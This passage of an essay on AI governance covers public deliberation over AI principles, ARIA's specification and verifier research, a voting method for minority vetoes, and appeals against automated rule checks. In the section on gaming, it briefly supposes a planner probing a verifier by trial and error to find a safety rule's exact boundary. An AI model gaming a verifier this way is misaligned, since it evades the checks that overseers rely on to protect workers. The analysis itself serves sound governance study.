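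*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar case for chatbots. People can understand written principles more easily than training on human raters' preferences, which makes public deliberation over an AI system's values more feasible. He and colleagues report that in one experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on them. The organisers kept statements that reached enough agreement within each group of like-minded participants and reworded them into instructions for training a model.

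He et al. object that many of the principles people voted for would be too vague to pass as legislation. People voted on the wording, but what it covered depended on how a model later applied it when judging responses. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also raises the concern that principles chosen by most participants govern a model's behaviour towards everyone, including those who disagreed. Hidden readings add to this concern, because even someone who voted with the majority for "fair treatment" could be subject to an interpretation that most of that majority would have rejected.

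Robodebt is harder to reconcile with the claim. The Social Security Act was public and explicit, and ministers read a proposal stating that the way officials assessed income would not change. An explicit rule can reassure overseers because they assume its words have their usual meaning. The claim holds only if the labelling function is public along with the specification, and somebody has to answer when an outsider objects to it.

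Explicit definitions may also make it harder to agree on a rule. He et al. note that legislators sometimes pass an ambiguous law because each side can expect its preferred meaning to prevail. Dalrymple et al. hope that certificates will help parties who distrust each other to cooperate, as inspections have done for nuclear treaties. Suppose two governments are negotiating a ban on "military use" of an AI system. If they have to decide before signing whether that covers mapping flooded roads for an army's relief convoys, they may not sign. If they leave the question open, one government's verifier may certify what the other regards as a breach.

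Legislators can leave such questions to the courts, but a verifier that returns only "approve" or "refuse" leaves none of them open. If the verifier could also return "undecided", and a joint committee ruled on those cases, the governments could keep some of the useful vagueness without letting a programmer settle the questions.

### What ARIA's projects have produced

ARIA has treated both auditing and public deliberation as research problems. It described its 2024 call for proposals as seeking ways for diverse groups to deliberate together about safety specifications and acceptable levels of risk. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 adds tools that would show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and where particular choices came from. Ammann also asks which institutions could keep the technology accountable and open to challenge. These are aims, and the results so far are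 modest.

The software company HASH says it leads the programme's research on interaction between people and AI. ARIA's programme page reports that HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and turned what it learned into mathematical models. In ARIA's interview *HASH* (2026), chief executive Dei Vilkinsons says that most of the important factors in these problems go unstated and that good ways of bringing them out are lacking. A process charted as ten steps may have fifty steps and twenty branches. His colleague Ciaran Morinan adds that people on the programme could take a while to discover that they meant completely different things by "specification".

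One of HASH's tools, Brunch, interviews a user in several phases and turns a rough idea into a structured specification. An interview is a promising way to question a rule like "width < 0.80" before an engineer writes it, since the program could ask what should happen with a pallet on castors. But the notice published with Brunch calls the software immature and doesn't yet recommend using it.

ARIA has also funded six teams to connect the technical work with law, governance and public values, on subjects including law-following AI and deliberative specifications. Markus Brill leads the team that studies how to combine people's safety preferences. He also co-wrote the most relevant result, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on which options a society should consent to when its members disagree. Each person ranks the options and marks the ones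 they find acceptable. The method returns every option that survives objections, which could be all of them or none, and leaves the final choice to a later stage.

An option can fail because too few people accept it, because it imposes too much on a minority, or because a clearly better one exists. For minorities, Dong and colleagues define the "disapproval veto core". A group S, out of n people, blocks option c if nobody in S accepts c and if

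μ(B) > 1 − |S|/n,

where B is the set of options that everyone in S prefers to c, and μ(B) is its share of all the options. The larger the group, the more options it can block.

The method could select which readings a verifier has to check. Suppose 100 workers consider ten cut-offs for "obstructed", from 75 to 120 cm in steps of 5 cm. Thirty of them work the night shift, always prefer a wider cut-off and accept nothing below 95 cm. They can block a cut-off if they prefer more than 70% of the list to it. They prefer nine of the ten options to 75 cm and eight to 80 cm, so they block both. They prefer only seven to 85 cm, which is exactly 70%, so 85 cm stays on the list. In a simple majority vote, the other 70 workers could have approved 80 cm.

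Dong and colleagues also require the method to identify who is responsible for each exclusion. A "witness function" returns the groups that block an option, which for 80 cm would be the night shift. A manager who wanted the narrower cut-off back would then know whom to persuade.

The result depends on which options are on the list. If the manager adds 60, 65 and 70 cm, the night shift can block an option only if it prefers at least ten of the thirteen options to it. It can now block only the three new cut-offs, so both 75 and 80 cm survive, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Before using this method to choose readings, an organisation would need a fair way to draw up the list, and probably a rule against padding it with options nobody wants.

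Dong and colleagues tested their methods on five datasets about elections, the ethics of AI and moral decisions, and found that methods which break one of the principles in theory also break it in practice. These results concern methods for combining opinions people have already given. ARIA has not yet reported a trial in which an outsider found a reading in a world model, objected to it and got it changed.

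### Gaming, delay and the regress of interpretation

Keeping a rule's exact boundary secret offers little protection in the warehouse. Publishing the boundary makes the rule easier to exploit, but a planner that can submit plans to the verifier can find the boundary anyway by trial and error, as in the nine-run search. Secrecy would still keep the definition from the night shift.

The objection is stronger when the adversary is a person who gets few attempts. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA shouldn't publish a list of the most dangerous sequences that pass its check. It could show the borderline cases to a regulator and vetted scientists, and publish the general definition and the number of disputed orders. This is less open, and the public has to trust the auditors, but it is still better than letting the company alone decide how to read the rule.

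Appeals also take far longer than automated checks. A warehouse that checks 300 plans a day would judge 9,000 under a contested definition while it waited 30 days for a ruling. Hearing an appeal on each plan would be unworkable, but most of those plans would raise the same question, so one ruling on an 86 cm gap could settle a large share of them. The company can also put the most likely difference cases to the safety officer before it switches the gatekeeper on, and use a stricter interim definition wherever refusing a plan does little harm and can be reversed.

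An appeal comes too late to help someone in a car crash. When a decision is fast and irreversible, an appeal can correct only the next version of the system, so most of the argument about what "safe distance" means has to happen before the car is on the road. Courts can still award compensation afterwards, and their findings can become precedents for every later release.

The deepest objection is that rules for interpretation also need interpreting. He et al. quote the view that "every application of a text to particular circumstances entails interpretation". To read "obstructed" according to the rule's purpose, somebody has to say what the purpose is. It might be to let people out within two minutes or to let firefighters in with their equipment, and the two could require different widths. A further rule for choosing between purposes would itself need interpreting. Precedents have the same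 problem, because somebody has to decide whether a new case is similar enough to an old one.

Legal systems handle this by giving certain people the authority to settle the argument, at least for the case before them. A ruling that this pallet, which leaves 86 cm clear, does not obstruct this exit needs much less interpretation than a principle about purposes. Extending the ruling to self-driving trucks is another interpretation, but if the gatekeeper records it as one, the next person who objects will know whose decision to challenge.
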